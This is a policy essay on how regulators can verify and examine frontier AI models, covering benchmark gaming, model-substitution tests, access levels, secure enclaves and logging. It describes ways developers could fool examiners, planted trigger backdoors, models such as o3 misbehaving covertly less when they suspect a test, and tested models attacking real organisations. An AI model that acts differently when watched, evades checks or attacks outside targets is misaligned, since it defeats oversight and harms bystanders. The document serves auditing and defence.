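On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick and let anyone download the weights. In *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta advertised a score of 1417 for Maverick on LMArena (now Arena), a public leaderboard where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The score put Maverick second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the announcement credited it to "an experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that Meta's materials described this variant as "optimized for conversationality".

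LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons and adding the downloadable version to the leaderboard, according to its statement, which independent AI researcher Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. The variant wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The downloadable Maverick ranked 32nd.

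Meta did not deny using a variant. Its spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena". Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, rejected a separate accusation that the company had trained its models on test questions. He attributed the uneven quality users saw to implementations that still needed stabilising. LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer, but Meta had broken no explicit rule of the site.

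Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. But according to The Decoder's report on the interview, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he had had almost nothing to do with the company's language models since the first Llama, so Meta's own fine print is better evidence than his account.

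Outsiders could resolve this because Meta had disclosed the variant and published the other version's weights, so LMArena could run both versions. An examiner of a closed model can't count on either disclosure or published weights.

The variant was also one of many. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private Meta models on the main leaderboard in the run-up to the Llama 4 release, or 43 including those on the vision leaderboard. They also found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard matched the one the public could use. Several of them work at Cohere, which enters its own models, and Arena disputes much of the paper. The two sides disagree mainly about how much a developer gains by testing many variants and publishing the best. Singh and colleagues estimate 50 to 100 points from simulations, while Arena calculates about 11 points after 50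 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes come in. The problem for an access rule is the same whoever is right, because a developer with 27 nearly finished variants has 27 plausible models to hand to an examiner.

One experiment by Singh and colleagues shows why an examiner can't identify a version by its score. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, under different names. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. But when the researchers entered two different variants of a larger Cohere model, the scores were 1097 and 1059, and those margins overlapped too.

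Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) now requires a developer that wants a model listed before its release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two turn out to differ, but the policy gives no method for checking. A law could punish a false confirmation, but a regulator would first need evidence that it was false.

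### Hashes and registers of checkpoints

The simplest evidence is a cryptographic hash, a short string, often 64 characters long, calculated from a file of any size. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and with a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

Suppose the developer of Larch computes the hash of Larch Release on the day of release and sends it to the regulator. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights. Months later, an examiner watches the developer's machine compute the hash of the file it is about to load. If the two hashes match, the file is the same one that was hashed on release day. Hashing two terabytes of weights at one gigabyte a second takes about 33 minutes, so the burden on an honest developer is small.

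A matching hash doesn't show that the file is the one the law names. If the developer had registered Larch Instruct under the name "Larch Release", the hashes would match at every later inspection. A mismatch can mislead as well. Engineers may save the same weights in another format or split them across a different number of files, and either will change the hash even though the model is the same. A rule should therefore fix the order and number format in which developers hash their weights, or let them register every copy they serve.

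Even if the examiner watches the hash being calculated, the machine can hash one file and then use another to answer questions. To rule this out, the examiner must control the machine or rely on secure hardware that certifies what it has loaded.

False labels are harder to maintain if the developer has to register each checkpoint on saving it, before anyone knows which ones an examiner will request. Besides the date and parent that a storage rule would already require, each entry would give the computing used and the hashes of the checkpoint and its parent. A developer that later wanted to pass off a weaker checkpoint as Helpful would need to have planned this from the start and registered dates and parents that fit. It could still leave a branch out of the register.

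### Comparing the answers

An examiner can also test the model that is answering. Asking it to identify itself doesn't work well. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied whether companies that sell access to a model could secretly substitute a cheaper one. The models they questioned named their family and developer, but gave reliable answers to fewer than 5% of questions about their size or numerical precision. A hidden instruction to claim another identity usually worked. The researchers also trained classifiers to distinguish a model's writing from that of a copy stored with less precision, and these did no better than chance. Earlier researchers using the same method had reached about 98% accuracy with unrelated models, and about 80% with larger and smaller models from one series.

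Statistical comparison does better. In a two-sample test, the examiner collects answers to the same prompts from a trusted reference copy and from the served model, and calculates whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy. They scored the agreement between any two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same fragment of text. The statistic is then:

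average agreement within the reference set + average agreement within the served set − 2 × average agreement between the sets

If both sets of answers come from the same model, answers should agree across the sets about as often as within them, and the statistic will be close to zero. If the models differ, answers agree less often across the sets and the statistic rises.

As a very small example, suppose the examiner asks Larch to complete "The tallest tree in the garden was the" with one word, and does this ten times with each source.

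| Source | "oak" | "ash" |
|---|---|---|
| Reference copy of Release | 8 | 2 |
| Served model | 3 | 7 |

The ten reference answers form 45 pairs, of which 29 match (28 pairs of oaks and one of ashes), or 0.644. Of the 45 pairs of served answers, 24 match, or 0.533. Of the 100 pairs with one answer from each source, 38 match, or 0.38. The statistic is 0.644 + 0.533 − 2 × 0.38, or about 0.42.

To find out whether 0.42 is large, the examiner runs a permutation test. The examiner puts all 20 answers in one pile, deals them at random into two groups of ten, and calculates the statistic again. If both sources are the same model, the labels "reference" and "served" are arbitrary, and a random deal should often give a statistic at least as large as the observed one. Software usually repeats the shuffle about a thousand times, but here the examiner can check all 184,756 ways of dealing the answers.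 In 12,892 of them the statistic is at least as large as the observed one, which gives a p-value of 0.07.

At the usual limit of 0.05, the examiner could not report a difference, even though eight oaks against three looks like a large one. With 20 answers from each source in the same proportions, the p-value would be about 0.004, which would be strong evidence of a difference.

Real tests use longer answers and more prompts. Gao and colleagues took 25 passages from Wikipedia, had each model continue them for 50 fragments, and collected about ten answers per prompt. Across alterations that included lower precision and hidden watermarks, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it caught the typical alteration about three times in four. It detected a change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers much less often. Swapping in a different model was easier to detect. Among 13 models, the test always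 told two apart unless both were Llamas, and for some Llama pairs it succeeded about three-quarters of the time.

Their fine-tuning result is the most useful one for an access rule. They trained a small Llama model further on computer code, and after only 42 training steps the test could use the Wikipedia passages to tell it from the original more than half the time. Without asking Release anything dangerous, an examiner might therefore detect that someone had retrained it.

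Cai and colleagues got less encouraging results from the same kind of test. On smaller models, its power to detect reduced precision stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%. A test with a 5% false-alarm limit flags an unchanged model about 5% of the time, so it was nearly worthless in the cases where its power was near 5%. A pass is therefore weak evidence that the right version was handed over until the examiner has shown that the test can detect the swap in question, for instance by running it on Release and Instruct.

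### False alarms

Honest developers have reason to worry about false alarms. If an examiner tests 25 prompts separately and allows a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one is about 72%. The examiner can lower the limit for each prompt to 0.2%, or pool all the prompts into a single statistic, as Gao and colleagues did.

Harmless differences in how a developer serves a model are harder to deal with. Chips and software round numbers slightly differently, which can shift the probabilities of some answers. Suppose Release outputs "oak" 80% of the time on the reference machine and 78% on the developer's. With ten answers from each, nobody would notice the gap. With 10,000 from each, it would typically give a p-value below 0.001, and the test would flag an honest developer for using different chips. More data makes this worse, because the test checks for any difference between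 the two sources, and a small one exists.

Serving differences can also be large. When Gao and colleagues tested commercial services that offered four Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Some were further from the original than a different model would be. The test can't show whether a company was cutting costs, had made a mistake or had added a watermark.

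The examiner should therefore measure the size of the difference as well as its significance. Before the examination, the developer would run Release on each hardware and software setup it normally uses, so that the examiner can see how much genuine copies differ. Only a larger difference would count against the developer, and the examiner should first ask for an explanation. The developer also has to disclose its sampling settings, which control how random the answers are, and any standing instructions, because a difference in either can make the same model look like a different one.

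### Where the reference comes from, and how to cheat

Researchers who tested Llama services could download the genuine weights. An examiner of Larch has no such copy to compare against, and a developer that handed over the wrong model might also supply a false reference.

For Release, the examiner can use the public product as a reference by opening an ordinary customer account, collecting answers to harmless prompts that no filter would block, and comparing them with answers from the model under examination. This would probably reveal a swap like the one with Maverick, whose variant wrote in a noticeably different style. If the developer can't tell which account belongs to the examiner, it would find it hard to rig the reference without giving its customers the wrong model too.

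A dishonest developer could still pass by sorting the prompts. Cai and colleagues describe a company that recognises likely audit questions, sends those to the genuine model and answers everything else with a cheaper one. A developer under examination would instead use the genuine Release for passages from Wikipedia and a weaker version for questions about breaking into networks. The European Commission can require the logs to be disabled, but a program can still sort prompts without recording them. The developer could also mix the two versions at random, which makes the difference between them harder for the test to detect.

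To counter sorting, the examiner can run the identity test on the dangerous questions themselves. This requires a reference copy without the product's filters, loaded from a file with a registered hash on a machine the examiner controls. It also helps to avoid repeating a question many times, since that can reveal the audit. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that needs only one served answer per prompt. The examiner draws about 100 answers from the reference copy and uses the copy's probabilities to rank the served answer among them. Over many prompts, the ranks should spread evenly if the models are the same, but may bunch towards one end if they differ.

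This check requires grey-box access, because the examiner needs the reference copy's probabilities. If the developer also reveals the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices, the examiner can regenerate an answer on the copy with the same seed and see whether it makes nearly the same choices. This removes most of the sampling noise, though not the rounding differences.

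### Evidence of training history

Customers never use Midpoint or Helpful, so there is no public product to compare them with. Gao and colleagues found that models from the same family resemble each other more than models of the same size do, so answers alone can suggest the right family, but they can't show where a checkpoint belongs on the tree.

Comparing the weights is more informative. A short course of further training usually moves each weight only slightly, so Larch Helpful's weights should be very close to Midpoint's. A model of the same design that started from different random weights would not match this closely. The developer can run this comparison on its own servers and give the examiner only the distances. Closeness shows that two checkpoints are related but not which came first.

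The examiner can replay part of the training to establish the order of the checkpoints. The developer supplies two neighbouring checkpoints from the register, along with the data, code and settings used between them. The examiner, or an engineer under supervision, loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps and compares the result with the later one. For reinforcement learning, the records must include the model's attempts and their scores. Rounding differences prevent an exact match, so someone has to replay the same steps twice to measure how much the results vary from rounding alone.

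Replaying training between checkpoints is expensive. Larch Release took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations after pre-training. If the developer had saved a checkpoint after every hundredth of that, replaying one stretch would take about 200,000 chip-hours, or $400,000 at $2 an hour. With a thousand checkpoints, the cost would fall to $40,000 per stretch, but at two terabytes each the checkpoints would fill 2,000 terabytes. An examiner who doubts Midpoint can replay just the stretches on either side of it, and a false Midpoint should fail that check.

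A determined developer could get past even this by training a decoy. It would train a deliberately weak branch from Instruct, keep perfect records and present one of that branch's checkpoints as Midpoint. Every replay along the branch would succeed. To catch the decoy, the examiner would have to follow the training records from Midpoint forward to Release, comparing weights at each registered checkpoint and replaying any stretch where they change suspiciously, and then compare Release with the model customers get. The records would have to connect the decoy branch to Release somewhere, and they would be false for that stretch.

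None of these checks finds a version the developer never registered. Finding one would take an audit of the whole company, including its computing records. Brundage and colleagues sort such audits into four levels by how much auditors must take on trust from the company. Only the highest level would rule out material deception, and they consider the top two not yet feasible. They recommend the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI, and the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

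No examiner can yet prove that the developer handed over the right version, so a law that demanded proof could not be met. A law can require a register, a hash check whenever the developer loads the model, and a comparison with the public product, repeated without warning during the examination in case someone changes the model. Gao and colleagues' audits cost less than a dollar each, but replays cost enough that a regulator should have to give a reason for ordering one, such as a gap in the register or a difference in the answers that the developer can't explain.

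## Choosing how much of the model examiners may reach

Once an examiner has the right version of Larch, the law must also specify how much of it the examiner may access. Developers object that each deeper form of access adds another way to steal the model or use it for harm.

### The threats in RUSI's report

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) describe these risks in detail in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. They identify seven categories of threat, plus weaponisation, the harm that the others can lead to.

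- Model theft: someone obtains a working copy, either by taking the weights or by distillation from the model's answers.
- Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough about the training methods and data to build a similar model.
- Model manipulation: someone alters the model itself, for example by planting a hidden trigger, and the change affects everyone who uses it afterwards.
- Jailbreak or safety bypass: someone gets past the safeguards without changing the model.
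- Accidental exposure: secret material gets out through a mistake, with no adversary involved.
- Credential compromise: an outsider gets in with an examiner's login.
- Access persistence: an account still works after the examination has ended, and someone uses it.
- Weaponisation: someone uses the model's abilities to do real harm.

They acknowledge that most of their examples don't come from examinations. In one that comes close, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in 2023, and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network from which no company can recall them.

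In a newer case, a handful of people in a private online forum got into Mythos, Anthropic's restricted-access model, on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that they used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor doing evaluation work for Anthropic. Fortune (2026) adds that they guessed where the model was from earlier leaked information about the company's practices. The group reportedly did not use Mythos for cyberattacks, and Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor. Nothing in these reports suggests that anyone copied weights or read activations. The intruders needed only a login that let them send prompts, which is the shallowest access an examiner can have.

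### How the experts rated each kind of access

Hurel and colleagues developed their ratings through three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consultations with individual experts. The 39 people who took part included examiners, security specialists and AI company staff. Some also commented on drafts. The ratings also draw on published research and reported incidents. The report describes no vote or scoring formula and calls the ratings indicative. Google supported the project.

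"High" means a form of access is a main route for the threat and the attack would be significantly harder without it. "Medium" means the access clearly helps but is not the main route, and "low" means its contribution is indirect or limited. A dash means the threat does not apply. The ratings therefore don't measure how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do. The report's summary counts six types of access and its text counts seven, but the matrix has eight rows because it separates training data from evaluation data.

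| Access to | Theft | Recon-struction | Manipu-lation | Safety bypass | Weapon-isation | Accidental exposure | Credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Internals, reading | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Internals, changing | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
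| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Connected tools and networks | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model's internals the most dangerous form of access. They rate queries among the least dangerous overall, but high for the risk of bypassing safeguards. That risk is a weak argument against letting examiners send queries, since customers can send them too and testing the safeguards is part of an examiner's job.

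The matrix doesn't distinguish between versions of a model. Querying Larch Release and querying Larch Helpful both fall in the first row, which is rated medium for weaponisation. Larch Helpful has no refusals to bypass, so by the report's definition its weaponisation rating should arguably be high.

The study also left out government regulators. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* likewise treats access by governments as separate from access by independent examiners. The protections that Hurel and colleagues recommend assume that a developer has granted access under a contract. A developer can refuse to sign until the examiner's security satisfies it, but it can't do this when a regulator orders access. A regulator can use the matrix as a checklist of threats, but its ratings may not apply to mandated access.

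### How internal values reveal a design

A model chooses the next fragment of text by turning a list of internal numbers into a score for every fragment in its vocabulary. Suppose Larch has a vocabulary of 100,000 fragments but a list of only 8,000 numbers. Each score is a fixed weighted sum of the same 8,000 numbers, so the scores can't all vary independently. An outsider who collects enough complete sets of scores can work out the 8,000 figure by counting the independent patterns in them. This figure, the model's width, helps a competitor estimate the model's size and running cost.

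An examiner who wants the probability of one forbidden sentence needs only a single probability for each fragment of that sentence. If the interface returns those instead of complete sets of scores, the model's width is harder to work out. Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients reveal more.

A thief can also learn from Larch's answers alone, by training another model to imitate them. If Larch completes a sentence with "oak", the imitating model learns one word from that query. If the thief can also see that Larch gave "oak" a probability of 80% and "ash" 20%, the imitating model learns about both words from the same query.

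A helpful-only model poses a more direct danger. Larch Helpful would answer anyone with a stolen login, whereas someone with a stolen login to Larch Release would still have to get past its refusals, and the developer can fix each weakness it discovers. If the weights leak, the difference between the two versions nearly disappears, because a thief could train away Release's refusals with little compute. Query access to a helpful-only model therefore requires strict login controls, and white-box access to any version requires strict protection of the weights.

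### What queries alone can miss

A developer could respond to these risks by allowing only queries. Stephen Casper and co-authors argued against this in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). In Hurel and colleagues' summary of the paper, examiners limited to queries can test only a few inputs, may choose them in a biased way, and may misidentify what causes the model's behaviour if they don't know its design.

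Suppose someone has planted a trigger in Larch that makes it obey any order containing three particular words in sequence. With 50,000 possible words there are 1.25 × 10¹⁴ sequences, and an examiner who tried 1,000 a second would need almost 4,000 years to test them all. With gradients, a program can calculate which changes of wording make the model more likely to obey and use them to guide the search, though it could still miss a well-hidden trigger.

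Queries are also a poor way to study a model that recognises tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that Apollo ran with OpenAI on o3. When the researchers removed passages of reasoning in which o3 suspected a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An examiner can't do this with ordinary queries, because it requires editing the model's reasoning while the model works.

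Reading a model's written reasoning may not be enough either. Apollo also cites Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview, which found signs that the model recognized it was being tested at a rate of 6.5% in its activations, compared with 0.8% in its written reasoning. Apollo has an interest in wider access, but both developers used these methods to learn something they would have missed with queries alone.

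### Interfaces and supervised rooms

The most common reply to the security objection is structured access, in which the weights stay on the developer's machines and the examiner works through an interface that permits only certain operations. These can go beyond sending prompts and reading answers. For example, the examiner might submit a detector for deliberate failure, have the developer's machine run it on Larch's activations, and receive only a score for each answer.

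A download limit can make copying a model's weights impractical while leaving room for ordinary tests. Suppose the developer lets the examiner download one gigabyte a day. Copying two terabytes of weights would take 2,000 days, even if the examiner found a way to reach them, whereas a hundred thousand written answers of five kilobytes each come to half a gigabyte. But if Larch has 100 layers that each produce 8,000 two-byte values per token, the raw activations for one 1,000-token answer take up 1.6 gigabytes. The examiner therefore has to analyse activations on the developer's machine and download only the results.

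The limit does little to prevent distillation, because it still lets written answers through, and it does nothing to stop an examiner who asks Larch Helpful for attack code. Structured access also keeps examiners from using any method the interface doesn't support.

Examiners routinely query models through interfaces, and developers have sometimes let them fine-tune models or see log-probabilities. White-box access is much rarer. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside examiner had piloted it on a closed model. Trask, Messing and colleagues write in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that many examiners do get direct access to weights for certain high-stakes tests, but mainly those with close ties to the developer, such as people working as its employees. Outsiders therefore seem to get this access more often by working inside the company than through an interface.

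Examiners who work in a supervised room on the developer's premises don't need a remote login. They use a company machine with no outside connection, and staff check any notes before the examiners take them out of the building. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries routinely use document rooms, escorts and personnel screening.

Having examiners work in a secure room at the developer's site keeps out intruders with stolen passwords and makes bulk copying difficult, though it can't stop people from memorizing secrets. It rules out tests that need the examiner's own computers or a model connected to the internet, and a small research group may be unable to send staff for a month. It also puts the examiner's confidential test questions at risk, because they have to go onto the developer's machine.

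### Secure hardware

Enclaves are meant to protect both sides. An enclave is a protected area of a chip that encrypts everything it holds in memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign a hash of the software it is running. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and check that the hash matches the software they expect.

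Trask and colleagues describe how a developer and an examiner can use this to hide their secrets from each other:

1. One of them rents an enclave and starts it with software that both can inspect.
2. Each checks the signed hash independently.
3. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the examiner uploads the prompts and the scoring code. Either may black out parts of the code, provided that the hidden parts use only approved operations that can't send data out.
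4. Both approve the code, and the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever party they have agreed on.

Two tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, aimed to keep the prompts from Google and the weights from the examiners. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that works on auditing, ran the first. Its prompts came from a reserve set of the safety benchmark AILuminate, and no model had processed them before. AVERI's staff graded the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran the second test, using private prompts on harmful content in the local context.

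Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the protection had gaps. Rewriting all of Google's code with open components was too difficult, so AVERI had to accept some code it couldn't inspect. Google's services also signed and verified the enclave's report. An enclave protects its users if the cloud company and the chip maker don't work together against them. Google was both the cloud company and the developer, so the examiners still had to trust the company they were hiding their prompts from. About half of the paper's authors work at Google.

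The pilot used a single Nvidia chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Larch would need at least 25 of them just to hold its weights, and they would have to work together as one protected system. Trask and colleagues name such clusters as their next step. They cite Nvidia's figure of under 5% for the extra computing and report no measurement of their own. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

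Progress has still been rapid. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the British institute used GPT-2, an old and very small model, and five rows of test data. In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that secure hardware for evaluations was one to four years away and noted that nobody knew how well existing chips would resist attack. By late 2026, a regulator could reasonably ask for a fixed test of a small model in an enclave, but not yet for the same protection for a model as large as Larch.

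Enclaves suit fixed tests better than open-ended investigation. An examiner who notices a strange answer may need new approval before running more code, and a model that can't send data out can't be tested with live internet tools. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes using special chips to prove that automated tests ran at regular intervals during training. An examiner might then get evidence about Larch Midpoint without receiving the checkpoint.

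### Cryptographic methods

Cryptography could protect the model without relying on the chip maker. In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer commits to a set of weights, much as it would by registering a hash. It then runs the test and produces a mathematical proof that those weights gave those answers. The examiner can check the proof without seeing the weights, and the developer can't substitute another model. But the developer has to see the test to run it. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, found this assumption in both auditing schemes of this type that they discuss.

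Secure multi-party computation can hide the test as well. Suppose the developer has a weight of 3, the examiner has a test value of 5, and they want to multiply the two without revealing either. A helper gives the developer the random number 10 and the examiner the random number 4. It splits the product of these random numbers, 40, into 23 for the developer and 17 for the examiner. The developer subtracts 10 from 3 and announces −7, and the examiner subtracts 4 from 5 and announces 1. Because neither side knows the other's random number, the announcements don't reveal the weight or the test value.

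The developer then calculates 10 × 1 + 23 = 33. The examiner calculates 4 × (−7) + (−7) × 1 + 17 = −18. The two results add up to 15, which is 3 × 5. In a real test the two sides would keep their shares separate through every later step and combine only the final answer, since an examiner who saw 15 at this point could divide by 5 and recover the weight. (Real systems also draw the random numbers from a very large range.)

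Two terabytes hold about a trillion weights at two bytes each, and a model of that size may perform a trillion such multiplications for every fragment of text, along with other operations that are harder to mask. Charnock and colleagues expect that privacy-preserving tools will have to become more efficient at large computations before examiners can rely on them at scale. The method is still a research project for frontier models, and it would also limit the examiner to calculations agreed in advance.

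### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues designed their three levels to help the two sides agree on what an examination requires. Level 1 lets the examiner query the model and see its raw reasoning, its standing instructions and a list of safety measures, for at least 20 business days. They think it might suit a minor update or a model with low systemic risk. Level 2 adds fine-tuning on the examiner's data, log-probabilities, control over sampling and a detailed account of the developer's own test methods. They think this level might suit a significant jump in ability, and that developers could clearly provide it today.

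Level 3 adds activations, gradients, full access to the classifiers and the developer's complete internal test reports, for more than 20 business days. It is reserved for models with a large jump in ability when the release decision depends on the results, or for cases where privacy-preserving tools can reliably support white-box work. A developer can combine levels, such as by offering deep access to the model but little information about its training.

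These levels rank how much an examiner can find out, not how much harm the access could do. Level 1 already includes helpful-only models, so a developer that chose the lightest level for a minor update would let outsiders query the version a criminal would most like to have. Brundage and colleagues instead class helpful-only models as "outside-the-box" access, together with source code and training data. A law guaranteeing "black-box access" would therefore cover Larch Helpful under only one of the two schemes.

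Researchers also disagree about fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues think level 2 is unlikely to pose significant security risks, but Hurel and colleagues count fine-tuning as changing a model's internals, their most dangerous category. Much of the disagreement goes away if the examiner fine-tunes an isolated copy that the developer deletes afterwards, because a trigger planted in that copy never reaches customers. The examiner could still train the copy not to refuse requests and then misuse it, so the copy needs the same protection as Larch Helpful.

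### The argument over logging

Logs deter misuse because an examiner who asks for attack code leaves a record. Hurel and colleagues recommend three measures that also depend on some record of what the examiner does: reviewing sessions to prevent theft, examining query patterns to detect reconstruction, and monitoring for unusual activity that may indicate a stolen login.

But the same record exposes the tests to the developer. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars detected the official test from signs such as speed and the position of the steering wheel, and changed how their emission controls worked. An AI developer usually knows when examiners are at work, so it wouldn't need to detect the test. If the logs showed 500 questions about one type of industrial control system, the developer could train the model to do badly on those questions.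 Test questions can also end up in later training data by accident. Some developers promise not to keep customers' data, but examiners may have no way to confirm this.

Keeping the tests secret from the developer can also weaken the examination. After the organisation now called METR examined an Anthropic model, Anthropic said it could have helped the examiners find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer could provide much of this help without seeing the tests, by giving examiners more information about the model.

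The developer could reduce the conflict by logging connections but not content. It would record who logged in, when, from which machine and how much data left. It could then spot an intruder on an unfamiliar computer or a download of several gigabytes without seeing the examiners' questions. Regulation 2026/1755 does not rule this out, because the Commission can have logging switched off only as far as its evaluation requires.

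Someone has to be able to read the content of the exchanges to catch an authorised examiner who asks Larch Helpful to plan an attack on a hospital, because connection records wouldn't reveal it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary who sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know, though they expect developers to resist giving up control. The intermediary could keep an encrypted log and open it only when there was evidence of misuse. It would need to delete the log after a fixed period, since a file of dangerous questions and answers is worth stealing. For a helpful-only model, this seems better than either full logging by the developer or no logging.

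### Matching access to the question

A regulator can avoid much of the security risk by deciding what it wants to know before deciding how much access to demand. The table lists four common questions about Larch, with the least access that can answer each and a suitable form of protection.

| Question | Least access that can answer it | Suitable protection |
|---|---|---|
| Can users get past the safeguards? | Black-box queries to the production system | An ordinary customer account that the developer can't identify |
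| How much could Larch help an attacker if the safeguards failed? | Black-box queries to a helpful-only version as skilled as Release | Named users, connection records and an encrypted log held by an intermediary |
| How likely is Larch to give one particular forbidden answer? | Log-probabilities for the fragments of that answer | An interface that returns only those values |
| Does Larch behave well because it recognises a test? | Raw reasoning that the examiner can edit, plus activations if Larch may not write its suspicion down | Analysis on the developer's machines, with only the results leaving |

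## Choosing and supervising the examiners

Technical limits on access reduce what examiners can take away, but examiners still have to use the model, and they will remember what they learn. Developers worry that examiners will take secrets to a rival, use the model for their own purposes, or run a test so carelessly that it harms outsiders. They also worry that a government will use its access for purposes beyond safety. Careless testing is by far the best documented of these dangers.

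### Taking secrets to a rival

There is no publicly known case of an examiner taking one AI developer's secrets to another. But in October 2026, people familiar with talks over embedded assessments told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators would take proprietary information to competitors. Download limits can't protect all of this information, because some of it isn't in any file. Charnock and colleagues give the example of knowing how engineers approach a security problem, which an examiner could pick up from a casual conversation.

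The best-known leak of a model sent to approved outsiders involved Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a licence that barred commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link to a full copy on the message board 4chan. Because the researchers had the files themselves, a single dishonest or careless recipient could leak them. Structured access largely avoids this risk. The case is weak evidence of how much a leak harms a developer, because Meta let the public download the weights of the next version, Llama 2, that July.

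In financial auditing, confidential information has leaked from a regulator to a company it inspected. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors in the United States, inspects a selection of each large firm's audits and keeps its inspection plans confidential. In 2015 one of its officials, Brian Sweet, left for the accounting firm KPMG and took inspection plans with him. The Securities and Exchange Commission charged six people in 2018, alleging that two other inspectors had passed on later plans, one of them while seeking a job at KPMG. KPMG staff used the plans to go back over the selected audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that also covered cheating on training exams.

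An AI examiner who hoped to work for a developer could tell it which hacking exercises were coming. The developer would have little reason to report the leak, so a regulator can't rely on developers to report every breach of confidence.

### Using the model for private ends

No authorised examiner is publicly known to have used a developer's model for crime or private gain. The closest case is the April 2026 intrusion into Mythos, in which a group used the login of someone at an evaluation contractor. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the group reportedly avoided offensive tasks to escape detection. A source also claimed that the group could access other unreleased Anthropic models.

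Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the group still had access when the story broke. Anthropic does not appear to have published the results of its inquiry, so it is unclear whether the contractor's employee shared the login deliberately. The contractor had access by agreement, not under a mandate, but an expert appointed by a regulator would also have a login that could be shared.

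### Tests that reached real organisations

In 2026, models being tested attacked real organisations in several incidents, apparently without anyone intending it. The table lists the three with the clearest public record.

| Incident | Who ran the test | Who was at fault |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | OpenAI | OpenAI, whose isolation and monitoring both failed |
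| Claude models attacked three organisations | Anthropic, in an environment built by its contractor Irregular | Both companies, which missed an open internet connection |
| Agents targeted people and projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code | The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) | AISI, which allowed internet access without live monitoring |

Charnock and colleagues also list a Meta model that got into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing. They attribute this to a misconfigured environment but don't say who configured it.

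Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the Claude incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was live. Either company could have found the mistake by testing the connection beforehand or watching the logs.

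The earliest incidents date from April, but Anthropic discovered them only in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. The two victims it initially reached hadn't noticed anything. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that a wider search raised the number of evaluations known to have reached the internet to four, all built by the same partner.

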